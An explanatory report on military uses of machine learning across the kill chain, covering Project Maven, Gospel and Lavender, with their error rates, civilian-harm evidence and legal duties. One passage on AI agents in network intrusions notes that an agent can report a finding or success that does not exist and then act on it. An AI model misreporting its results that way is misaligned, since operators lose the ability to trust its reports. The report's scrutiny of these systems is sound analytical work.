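# Algorithmic Warfare Across the Kill Chain: Machine Learning in Intelligence, Targeting and Infrastructure Sabotage

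## The kill chain and where machine learning enters it

Algorithmic warfare is the use of software, mostly machine learning, for military work that people used to do by hand, such as watching video, translating intercepted messages, choosing what to attack and breaking into an enemy's networks. In machine learning, developers train a program on examples instead of writing out its rules, so it can find a tank in a photograph without anyone specifying what a tank looks like. The armed forces of the United States, Israel and Ukraine use such programs, as do hackers who work for states. Few of the programs attack anything themselves. Most pass a result to a person or another program, and several more people or programs may handle it before anybody fires. We therefore need to know where a program sits in this sequence to judge what it contributes.

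Soldiers call that sequence the kill chain. Johnson, Green and colleagues of the US Naval Postgraduate School, in *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain* (2023), explain that it is called a chain because an attack needs every decision and action in it, and an interruption at any point breaks it. US doctrine has six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage and assess), which overlap and repeat in practice.

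### One launcher, six steps

Suppose a truck-mounted rocket launcher fires on a town from an orchard at night and is parked in a farm shed a few kilometres away by day. To *find* it, someone has to notice a flash, a radar trace or an odd truck on drone video. To *fix* it, the attacker establishes its exact position and confirms that it is a launcher and not a grain lorry. The attacker then has to *track* it as it moves between the shed and the orchard. Most of the judgement comes in the *target* step, which involves deciding whether the launcher is worth attacking now, ahead of everything else on the list, whether the rules of engagement allow it, and which weapon to use. To *engage* is to give the order and fire. To *assess* is to check the shed afterwards for whether the launcher was destroyed and whether anybody else was inside, and to decide whether to fire again.

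People once did all of this. Analysts examined photographs or watched drone video, linguists translated intercepts, targeting staff matched weapons to targets, and a commander approved the strike. In the Second World War, going from an aerial photograph to a finished target file could take weeks or months, according to CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'*, a commentary by academics. That is too slow for targets that can move, as the United States found in 1991 with Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers. Armed drones later put the camera and the missile on one aircraft, but people still had to watch the video, and by 2010 the US Air Force worried that it had more footage than its analysts could review.

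Targeting also took a lot of labour. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, mentions targeting work that required a team of 2,000 in 2003. The documents behind The Intercept's *A Visual Glossary* suggest that the line of approval for drone killings away from declared battlefields ran up to the president. According to *What is the kill chain, and how does AI help*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, even an ordinary artillery mission coordinated by hand could take 15 to 20 minutes or longer from sighting to first shot.

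People also made mistakes when they did this work manually. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes the Georgetown centre, which called the manual process "riddled with inefficiencies and the potential for errors". Johnson and colleagues begin with the cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew made a hurried decision under stress during the Iran-Iraq war and shot down an airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. A model's errors should therefore be compared with those of the people it replaces, but armies classify these systems and publish little that would allow the comparison.

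### The models and their usual errors

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that critics and enthusiasts both treat "AI" as one thing, even though an objection to one kind of system often doesn't apply to another. This is true of targeting, where the steps use different models that go wrong in different ways. Airwars, a non-profit that studies civilian harm in war, catalogues these errors in *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive report published with the AI Now Institute in July 2026. The report is advocacy, and its subtitle includes the phrase "flawed technologies", but it identifies which model does what.

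Finding and fixing rely on computer vision. A model scans drone video or satellite images for vehicles of the right shape, or compares this week's picture of the farm with last month's and flags changes. Airwars warns that such models perform poorly when context or lighting varies, and that change detectors may not distinguish a threat from ordinary variation. A harvester under a tarpaulin can be mistaken for a launcher. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine claims that its Avengers software identifies 70% of enemy equipment on video in real time. That figure is the share of real equipment that the software detects. It doesn't measure precision, the share of the software's alarms that are correct, which a commander needs to know before firing on a shed.

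Tracking over days or weeks uses pattern-of-life analysis. Software records where vehicles and phones go, learns their routines, and flags movements that depart from a routine or resemble those of a known launcher crew. The usual error is mistaking people for combatants because their movements are similar. A farmer who drives to the same shed every morning, for example, shares much of the crew's pattern. Airwars names similar routes as one reason tracking systems make this error.

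Models can also score people. If the attacker wants to know who drives the truck, a model can combine call records, social-media contacts and camera sightings into one number for how likely a person is to belong to the enemy force. Airwars describes two types of model used for this: decision trees, which sort people by a series of yes-or-no questions, and random forests, which combine the results of many such trees. It warns that these models often class civilians as combatants. This happens partly because fighters are a small share of any town, so even a low error rate among civilians puts many of them on the list.

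Matching weapons to targets, which is part of the target step, is more like planning a timetable than perceiving something. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* lists some of the factors used by the recommender in Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, including suitable ordnance, flying time, what each aircraft carries, and where friendly troops are. Such a program relies on the data it is given, so if the database places a launcher in the open when it is really ten metres from a farmhouse, the program will recommend too large a bomb. None of the factors Sandboxx lists concerns civilians, so an estimate of harm to them has to come from elsewhere.

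Large language models are used at nearly every step, because every step produces text. Wood and colleagues note that vendors offer them for briefings, draft reports and plain-language database queries, and Airwars adds the translation of intercepts. Their usual errors are making things up and losing nuance. In *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a Democracy Now! interview about the report, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, cited an Associated Press investigation of Israeli operations in Gaza. She said that a model had taken an Arabic word for something like "payment" to mean "payload", which put people on a target list, though somebody caught the mistake in that instance.

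Less is public about the last two steps. In *Человек в контуре — только на бумаге* ("The human in the loop, only on paper"), a Russian trade-press summary of the Airwars report, Antipov (2026) mentions that drones may use recurrent neural networks during an attack and that these work worse under jamming. Such networks process sequences, such as successive video frames. Damage assessment is also prone to error, since a picture from above shows the hole in the shed roof but not who was under it.

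### The same sequence on a network

Johnson and colleagues also count "soft" kills, which neutralise a target without destroying it. An enemy might black out the rail yard that the launcher's rockets pass through, possibly through a computer network, instead of bombing the launcher.

Three analysts at the arms maker Lockheed Martin, Eric Hutchins, Michael Cloppert and Rohan Amin, adapted the military sequence for network defenders in 2011. Their cyber kill chain has seven steps: reconnaissance, preparation of the malicious software, delivery, exploitation of a weakness, installation, remote control, and action on the objective. Reconnaissance corresponds to find and fix, and the final action corresponds to engage. The steps between have no real counterpart in a missile strike, because a missile does not have to be established inside its target before it can do damage. An intruder may remain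 in a network for months and may plan to do nothing there until a war begins, a practice called pre-positioning.

Damaging machinery takes an extra stage. The substation that feeds the rail yard has an industrial control system, the computers that open and close its breakers. In a 2015 paper for the SANS Institute, a security training company, Michael Assante and Robert M. Lee described a second stage after the intrusion, in which the attackers develop and test an attack for one particular installation. They need to understand the physical process, including which breaker feeds the yard, how the protective equipment reacts when it opens, and how soon staff can drive out and close it by hand. Intruders without this knowledge may still wipe the office computers, but they cannot reliably cause a blackout.

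The most important model type here is the AI agent, a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out a multi-step task by itself. An agent can survey a network, sort what it finds and choose the next move. It can also report a finding or success that does not exist, then base its next step on it. On Democracy Now!, presenter Nermeen Shaikh cited a Financial Times account of a suspected Chinese attack on a government target in Taiwan, in which AI kept re-ranking possible attack plans as evidence came in. If the account is right, software did the planning during the intrusion. Shaikh mentioned no physical damage.

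### Who decides, and at how many steps

Most of the software above consists of decision-support systems, which analyse data and make recommendations while a person formally decides. Wood and colleagues date these systems to the 1970s, long before machine learning replaced their hand-written rules. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a person approving that target. Diplomats have argued about autonomous weapons for years, and SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, observes that attention to decision-support systems is now growing too.

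A person *in the loop* has to approve each action before it happens, as when a commander must press a key to fire a missile at a launcher. A person *on the loop* watches the system act and can stop it, as when a drone will attack the launcher unless the commander calls it off within ten seconds. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for gradually moving people from in the loop to on the loop, because soldiers are costly and vulnerable. Its example is the rescue of two US airmen shot down over Iran in April 2026, which took 155 aircraft.

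Khlaaf considers the line between decision support and autonomous weapons "pretty superficial in practice" because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. An officer who approves every recommendation under time pressure has no effect on the outcome. US commanders disagree, and in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* they distinguish AI that supports the chain from AI that controls it. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, has said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot.

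People now quote a figure from the Airwars report against that assurance. According to Antipov, the report says that in some operations humans took a direct part in only two of six steps, partly oversaw one more, and left the rest to run automatically. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Airwars took it from a recent book on US military AI, and Antipov names neither the book nor the operations. The report's own scenario can't confirm the figure because it is fictional, since outsiders cannot reconstruct a classified system at work. Antipov's headline attributes four of the six steps to AI, which includes the one that humans partly oversaw.

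The count also depends on how the chain is divided. Airwars uses six stages, beginning with sensors and data, that do not match the six US steps. Johnson and colleagues split the US steps into 28 functions. Six of these fall within the target step, including setting priorities, selecting the attack option and verifying the rules of engagement. A commander who verifies the rules but leaves the priorities and the attack option to software counts as "involved" in the target step when the chain has six steps, but is absent from most of that step when it is divided into functions.

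Cooper's statement and the two-of-six figure can both be true, because an officer who makes the final decision needs to be present only near the end of the kill chain. The dispute is over how much the officer can know by then about what happened in the find, fix and track stages.

### When errors travel down the chain

The story in the Airwars report illustrates the difficulty. A phone enters a watched area around a disused community centre and sends a text that, according to translation software, includes the words "launching soon". The analyst cannot read the dialect and the duty translator is away. The phrase triggers an emergency protocol. Software matches the phone to a man named Christo, and a scoring system gives him seven out of ten, exactly the threshold for membership of the opposing army. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, much of it machine-translated posts,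 skips part of it, and confirms. A drone's vision software then identifies "military-aged males" loading boxes into trucks, and the analyst recommends a strike.

Four of these steps are translation, matching the phone to a man, scoring him, and recognising the scene at the trucks. Suppose each is right 90% of the time, and a mistake in one does not change the chance of a mistake in another. All four would then be right about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so about a third of cases would contain at least one error. Khlaaf puts the baseline reliability of such systems far lower, at 30 to 60%. At 60%, all four steps would be right only 13% of the time. However, she gives no source for the range and does not tie it to any particular system or task, so it is weak evidence.

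These findings may not be independent. Suppose the text was about a shop "launching soon". The mistranslation creates a false emergency, which cuts the review to three minutes. The posts the analyst skims in that time were also machine-translated, so they may contain the same error, and the alarming message makes a few boxes look like munitions. Several findings then seem to confirm each other, although they all result from one bad input.

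In the extreme case, all four steps depend wholly on one input that is right 90% of the time. All four are then right together in 90% of cases, which looks better than the 66% expected if their errors were independent. But they are all wrong together in the other 10%, which would happen only once in 10,000 cases with independent errors (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement among the four steps would be strong evidence if their errors were independent, but when they share an input, it is no stronger evidence than a single result. Real systems fall somewhere between the two extremes, and no army has published where. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), an opinion piece, describes a hypothetical case of the same mechanism, in which a partly invented intelligence assessment feeds a targeting recommendation and wins approval in seconds.

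A person in the loop is therefore most useful when they bring in information the software did not supply, such as by calling the absent translator or checking a different sensor. An analyst who sees only the chain's outputs is relying on the same faulty input.

### Three legal duties

The law of armed conflict requires such checks whatever tools an army uses. *Distinction* means that attackers may target only combatants and military objectives. The launcher is a lawful target, but the farmer is not unless he takes a direct part in the fighting. *Proportionality* forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. If a family sleeps beside the shed, somebody has to weigh their lives against the loss of one launcher, and a score out of ten is no substitute for that judgment. *Precautions* require the attacker to do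 everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be what it seemed.

Speed affects which precautions are "feasible", since three minutes allow less verification than three hours. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an army that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time to excuse omitting precautions. On that reading, Christo's analyst could cite the three minutes as an excuse only if the threat itself had imposed them, but in the story a translation program imposed them.

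## Project Maven: fusing surveillance data into targets

Project Maven is the Pentagon's best-known programme for finding targets with machine learning. It began in April 2017, when Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. The team had the narrow job of getting software that could label vehicles and people in drone video. The programme has since produced the Maven Smart System, which more than 100,000 people now use. The system is a map on which military staff can see a possible target, choose a weapon for it and order the strike.

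### From drone video to a permanent programme

Satellite images had added to the backlog of drone video that analysts could not get through. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the team day to day, wanted the programme to do more than label video. Much of what outsiders know about this comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of the 2026 book *Project Maven*. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Cukor had much of the vision behind the programme before it started. He has said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Those figures are only an impression, but they explain why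 the programme moved from detecting objects to intelligence fusion, or combining data from many sources into one picture.

Google supplied the early technology. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) reports that more than 3,000 Google employees signed a protest letter in 2018, several engineers resigned, and the company let the contract expire. Palantir, which sells software for combining data, took over. According to CSIS, it joined shortly after Google left. Pigman dates its arrival to 2024, but that was the year of its initial contract for the Smart System.

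"Maven" refers to the whole programme, including its computer-vision models, which the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) produces. The Maven Smart System is Palantir's platform, which displays the models' output alongside other data. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that the 2024 contract was to bring the platform to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or for a function such as transport.

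That contract had a ceiling of $480 million, which the Pentagon raised to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. In July 2025 the Army signed a further agreement with Palantir for up to $10 billion, which covers Palantir's products in general and replaced 75 separate contracts. Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026) quotes the Army as calling the $10 billion a maximum potential value, so the agreement does not commit the Army to any spending. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* is therefore misleading when it presents the two deals as growth from $480 million to $10 billion in 14 months.

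James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference in September 2026 that the Maven Smart System had over 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January, as the Iran war raised demand (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). By then every combatant command had the system. NATO bought its own version in March 2025 and announced that it reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 (NATO, 2026). In October the US Marine Corps opened accounts to staff at all levels (The Vanguard USA, *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*). Many users never work on targeting, because the military also uses the platform to track cargo, troops and supplies.

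On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defence, ordered officials to make the Smart System a "program of record" by the end of September. This status gives a programme formal approval and its own place in the Pentagon's long-term budget. His memo, described in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), also transferred NGA's responsibilities for the platform to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. NGA's own part of Maven had become a program of record in 2023, according to Intelligence Community News' *Palantir expands Maven Smart System*, so the 2026 order concerned the Palantir platform.

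It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Eight days before it, Harper still described the change as something Feinberg had directed, and officials do not seem to have announced since then that it was complete. Under the memo, officials could move the dates if a step threatened to disrupt service to troops. Funding is also unsettled. The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for the Smart System and a related platform, the Joint Fires Network, for fiscal 2027. In November 2026 Congress had not yet passed that year's defence bills, and the government was running on stopgap funding that expires on 11 December, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*.

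### From a sensor feed to a strike

Most public knowledge of how the system works comes from Palantir's documents and from demonstrations, including one that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave in March 2026. A former senior defence official described that demonstration to DefenseScoop as an "extended Palantir commercial". These sources show the order of the steps but give little idea of how well each works in a war.

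In the example of the rocket launcher in the farm shed, the system first ingests data. Sandboxx reports more than 150 types of sensor, including satellites, drones, ground radar and intercepted signals, along with social-media posts. According to Manson, US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, had 179 separate data sources in 2024. US officials say the system also processes about 6 million pages of text a day, according to UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*. Many of the sensors have their own data formats, so the software has to convert their data before a radar trace from the orchard and a video frame of the shed can appear on the same map.

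Computer-vision models then search the images. These convolutional neural networks detect small visual patterns such as edges and combine them into larger shapes. Developers trained them on millions of labelled pictures. When a model detects something of interest, the software draws a yellow box around it and attaches coordinates and a label. At this stage, the launcher's label is only a word such as "truck", which an analyst can confirm or reject. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones.

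Fusion puts that box on a map with everything else the military knows about the place. Manson, in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, compares the map to "Google Earth for war", with white dots that show details such as an object's elevation, its coordinates and whether it is friend or foe. Analysts used to gather this information from several disconnected systems, sometimes on paper printouts. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports the AI chief's estimate that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" of those systems. An analyst can now see at once that a radar trace, an intercepted call and a video detection all point to the shed. That agreement is strong evidence only if the three sources are independent, and the sources in the file on Christo were not.

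The next step is target nomination, which means proposing an object for attack. Accounts differ on whether the software or a person does this. Sandboxx writes that the software nominates targets to its users. In Stanley's demonstration, a person selects the object with a few mouse clicks and moves it into a targeting workflow. Both accounts may be accurate, since a user who clicks on a box the software has already drawn is partly choosing the target and partly agreeing with the software.

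Maven's recommender then ranks the aircraft, artillery or other weapons that could hit the shed. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. CSIS says the interface also shows where civilians are.

After someone approves an option, the order can go out electronically. Maven first sent fire orders to a rocket launcher in a 2020 test, and by 2023 it was passing fire missions to the Army's artillery software during real operations in the Middle East. Stanley, as quoted by DefenseScoop, goes straight from selecting an option to "actioning" the target and mentions neither a lawyer nor an estimate of civilian harm. US forces may well consult lawyers and make such estimates outside the software. Drones and satellites then send back pictures of the shed for the damage assessment, and the cycle can start again.

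Language models came later, and Palantir connects them through a layer of its software called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. In November 2024, Palantir announced that the platform would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks. The Pentagon has since set out to replace Claude after a dispute with Anthropic. Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed describe tools for asking questions about uploaded documents, building assistants that can use the system's data, and searching the rules on which intelligence may be shared with allies. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's technology chief at NGA, told Manson that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop plans.

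The language models therefore mostly work on data that a vision model has already labelled. A language model could summarise a week of truck sightings near the shed and suggest that they match a launcher crew's routine. If the vision model had mistaken a grain lorry for the launcher, the summary would repeat the mistake in confident prose, where it would be harder to spot than in a blurry picture.

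Maven's uses further from combat are better documented. In The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, an official at US Transportation Command says a tool inside Maven takes about 15 seconds to summarise the previous 24 hours of aircraft and cargo movements, a job that used to occupy four or five people for hours. Nobody outside the command appears to have checked the figure.

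Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth has said that by June 2026 NGA would begin using Maven to send commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, with no human involved in disseminating it, Tom's Hardware reports. He was describing intelligence reports, not strike orders, but a commander who orders a strike because of one may be the first person in the chain to examine the evidence.

### The claims about speed and accuracy

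The best-known claim about Maven is that 20 people can use it to do the work of 2,000. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In the passage that CSIS quotes, the corps used the Smart System to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a cell widely regarded as the most efficient in US military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

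This finding about productivity is real but limited. The corps achieved the result in its Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, and an exercise cannot fully reproduce an enemy who hides, jams sensors and lives among civilians. The two headcounts may also measure different things, because the wording does not make clear whether all 2,000 people worked in the 2003 cell or many supported it from elsewhere. Matching the cell's output also does not show how many of the proposed targets were correct.

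Palantir employees have since stretched the claim. Chad Wahlquist, whom Sandboxx calls Maven's chief architect, said that he "saw stats" in which 20 people replaced 2,000 intelligence officers. He gave no source, so he was probably repeating the same finding. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, told Bloomberg that planning about a thousand targets for the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the equivalent for twice as many targets in two weeks. By those figures, productivity rose more than a thousandfold. Yet Sankar concluded that Palantir makes US troops "50 times more productive than the adversary", which compares them with the enemy rather than with US planners in 2003. His baseline of 50 to 100 people is also far below 2,000, presumably because planning strikes in advance is a different job from pursuing targets that appear suddenly.

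Whitworth is also the source of the commonly cited figure of 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Twenty people reviewing that many would each have 72 seconds per recommendation. Actual strikes are much slower. By Stanley's count, US forces hit 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, or about 14 an hour. The figure of 1,000 describes how fast the software can produce candidates, and most of the remaining time goes on what people and weapons have to do afterwards. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and language models a further five times. CSIS repeats the claim but cites no test to support it.

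Accuracy figures are older and less favorable. In 2024 Manson reported for Bloomberg that people in the 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, and that Maven's accuracy could fall below 30% in snow. According to Manson's book, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the earliest models did worse, scoring below 30% and sometimes below 10% in unfamiliar terrain under uncertain conditions.

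These figures are out of date, since the Pentagon has had more than two years to retrain its models, and newer comparable figures do not seem to be public. They also do not cover the models' precision or how well an analyst does with Maven compared with working alone. A model that is right 60% of the time could still help a careful analyst by finding vehicles the analyst would have missed, but it could also make a hurried analyst perform worse.

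### Did Maven change how many civilians died?

A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". CSIS claims that the system can speed up targeting decisions without reducing analytical rigour. Neither provides data on civilian deaths to support its claim.

Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, looked for such data in Somalia, where the United States has fought the Islamist group Al Shabaab with drones and special forces for years. The study compares the two years before Maven reached Baledogle airbase there in December 2017 with the two years after. Shabibi (2026) takes that date from Manson's reporting in *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars version of the study. The counts come from an Airwars database that draws on military statements, news reports, social media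 and documents that journalists obtained under freedom-of-information law, according to The Intercept's (2020) report on its launch. Bot Mutiny gives the results, and dividing deaths by strikes gives the deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

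Minimum deaths more than tripled, mostly because the number of strikes rose 2.4-fold, from 64 to 153. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from one in seven (about 9 strikes) to one in five (about 31). With counts this small, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four even if the true risk per strike had not changed.

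Shabibi acknowledges a rival explanation. In March 2017, months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces there needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The new rules dropped that standard, and the administration let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes. Looser rules would likely produce more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike, which is the pattern in the table. The "before" period also mixes the two sets of rules, because about its last nine months came after the change.

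Later years suggest that the rules and the president's policy affected the number of strikes more than Maven did. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes in Somalia in Barack Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first term and 51 under Joe Biden. Strikes there thus fell by three quarters under Biden, even as Maven was spreading through the US military. These counts don't show whether Maven made individual strikes more or less dangerous for civilians. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, which also used Airwars data, examined 884 US air operations in four countries and linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm commanders may accept.

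The death counts also depend on the standard of evidence. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* counts at least 91 civilian deaths since 2007 in incidents where Airwars rates the reporting as fair or the US military has confirmed the harm. The study counts 104 deaths across two periods totaling only four years, so it must include incidents with weaker evidence. The US military acknowledges five deaths in total.

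A before-and-after comparison cannot separate Maven's effect from that of the new rules, so the study does not show that Maven increased civilian deaths. Its narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence of AI reducing harm, is still valid. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, but they can't because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

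### Two strikes with names attached

Maven has been linked to deaths or injuries in two individual cases. In one, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha one night in October 2019. About 300 metres away, a man named Barakat was driving home from work at an olive press with two friends. According to Manson's book, which revealed Maven's part in the raid, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians and never released the results of a second review.

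Shabibi calls this an "AI-powered attack", but by his account the software correctly detected a vehicle. It could not identify who was inside or why they were driving there. If Barakat's account is right, the fatal error came afterwards, when the commander treated a vehicle near the raid as a threat. Maven still mattered, because US forces might never have noticed the three men without the detection. Better recognition rates would not prevent this kind of error, and might make it more common by bringing more vehicles that pose no threat to a commander's attention.

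The other case is the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim in February 2024. US forces carried out 85 strikes on Iran-backed groups in Iraq and Syria that night, and an official later said Maven's algorithms had helped to choose targets, according to Press.lv's *Проект Maven*. The military acknowledged that a strike had most likely killed al-Rawi and sent his family a letter of condolence. Airwars (2026), which investigated the death with The Independent, believes this may be the first time the United States has acknowledged killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike.

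The word "may" is necessary because the official was describing the night's strikes in general. When Airwars and The Independent asked about particular strikes, a military spokesperson replied that there was "no way of knowing" whether those strikes had used AI. This is surprising, since Maven is promoted as taking a target from detection to strike order in one system. If the answer is true, the Pentagon cannot compare strikes with and without Maven any better than Airwars can, and it has no basis for saying that Maven protects civilians. It could start to build that basis by recording whether a Maven detection preceded each strike.

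## Israel's Gospel and Lavender: lists of buildings and people

Israel has used at least three targeting programs in the Gaza war, which began after Hamas attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023. Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures to bomb. Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. A third tool, Where's Daddy?, signals when a listed person has come home.

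Intelligence officers have described how staff used these programs in the war. Most spoke anonymously to one journalist, Yuval Abraham of the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (+972 Magazine, November 2023) draws on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) draws on six officers who served in the war. Fortune (2024) reported on the second investigation but could not verify its unnamed sources.

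### How Gospel proposes buildings

In 2019 the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) set up a division of several hundred people to produce targets with the help of AI. Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said Israel used to create about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but the new "machine" produced 100 a day during the fighting in May 2021. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) converts this into a rise of 72,900% by assuming the daily rate lasts all year. That percentage means little because the fighting lasted 11 days.

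Less is publicly known about how Gospel works than about how Lavender works. In a June 2024 explanation summarised in the same article, the IDF said that Gospel combines intelligence and points analysts to objects that may be connected to armed groups. It said an analyst must then investigate each suggestion and an authorised officer must approve it. A former intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that a person looked at each target but did not need to spend much time on it, because the emphasis was on quantity.

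The magazine's sources sort the targets that Israel bombed into four groups: tunnels, the homes of suspected militants, ordinary military targets such as rocket launchers, and "power targets". Power targets are towers and public buildings, which Israel destroys partly so that shocked civilians will put pressure on Hamas. The IDF counted 1,329 power targets among the 2,687 targets in the first five days. The sources connect Gospel most directly with homes.

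The IDF said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, or about 430 a day. In the 51-day war of 2014 it hit between 5,266 and 6,231, or at most 122 a day. Officers who served in 2014 and 2021 said the air force ran out of targets of military value in those operations, but in 2023 it did not. At the rate of 100 a day that Kochavi gave, Gospel would have produced only 3,500 of the 15,000 targets. Either Gospel had become much faster, or most of the targets came from older files, other programs and manual work. The IDF has not published a breakdown of targets by source.

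A senior Israeli intelligence official said in November 2023 that Gospel allowed strikes with "minimal damage to non-combatants". Critics quoted in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) called the system unproven. By 23 November, authorities in Gaza had counted 14,800 dead, including about 10,000 women and children, while the IDF estimated it had killed between 1,000 and 3,000 militants. Even the higher estimate is about a fifth of the total, so the harm to non-combatants was not minimal, though we can't know what militants' share of the deaths would have been without Gospel.

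### How Lavender turns a score into a strike

Imagine a rescue worker employed by Gaza's Hamas-run civil defence service. He is not a fighter, but his brother-in-law is.

The process starts with surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The computer scientist Rainer Rehak, interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), says this data includes phone locations, call records, payments, camera footage and family ties. The call records would include the rescue worker's calls to his brother-in-law.

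Lavender compares residents with known militants. According to Rehak and Human Rights Watch (2024), it probably uses positive-unlabelled learning. Developers give the program the records of people they believe to be militants, along with unlabelled records of everyone else, both civilians and unidentified militants. The program looks for features that the known militants share and scores every resident from 1 to 100 by resemblance to those militants. Mistakes are hard to measure because a false alarm looks the same as a newly discovered militant until someone investigates.

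Yossi Sariel, who commanded Israel's signals-intelligence unit, Unit 8200, described a similar "target machine" in a 2021 book. His examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. In a war, many civilians lose phones and flee their homes. A source who worked with Lavender's developers also said that they had included civil defence workers among the "Hamas operatives" in the training data, so the program had learned to treat people like the rescue worker as Hamas members.

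Officers choose the threshold, the score above which a person becomes a potential target. The head of Unit 8200's data science centre said in a 2023 lecture, "We rank the results and determine the threshold".

At first, staff used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, Abraham's sources say, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without reviewing the underlying intelligence. A senior officer, identified as B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, checking that the voice on the phone was male, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. At that speed, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. This check would catch a phone carried by a woman, but not a male rescue worker listed by mistake.

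B. nevertheless defended relying on statistics, saying he trusted them more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Grief and anger could distort an analyst's judgment, but the program had learned from labels that people chose, so it could repeat their mistakes thousands of times.

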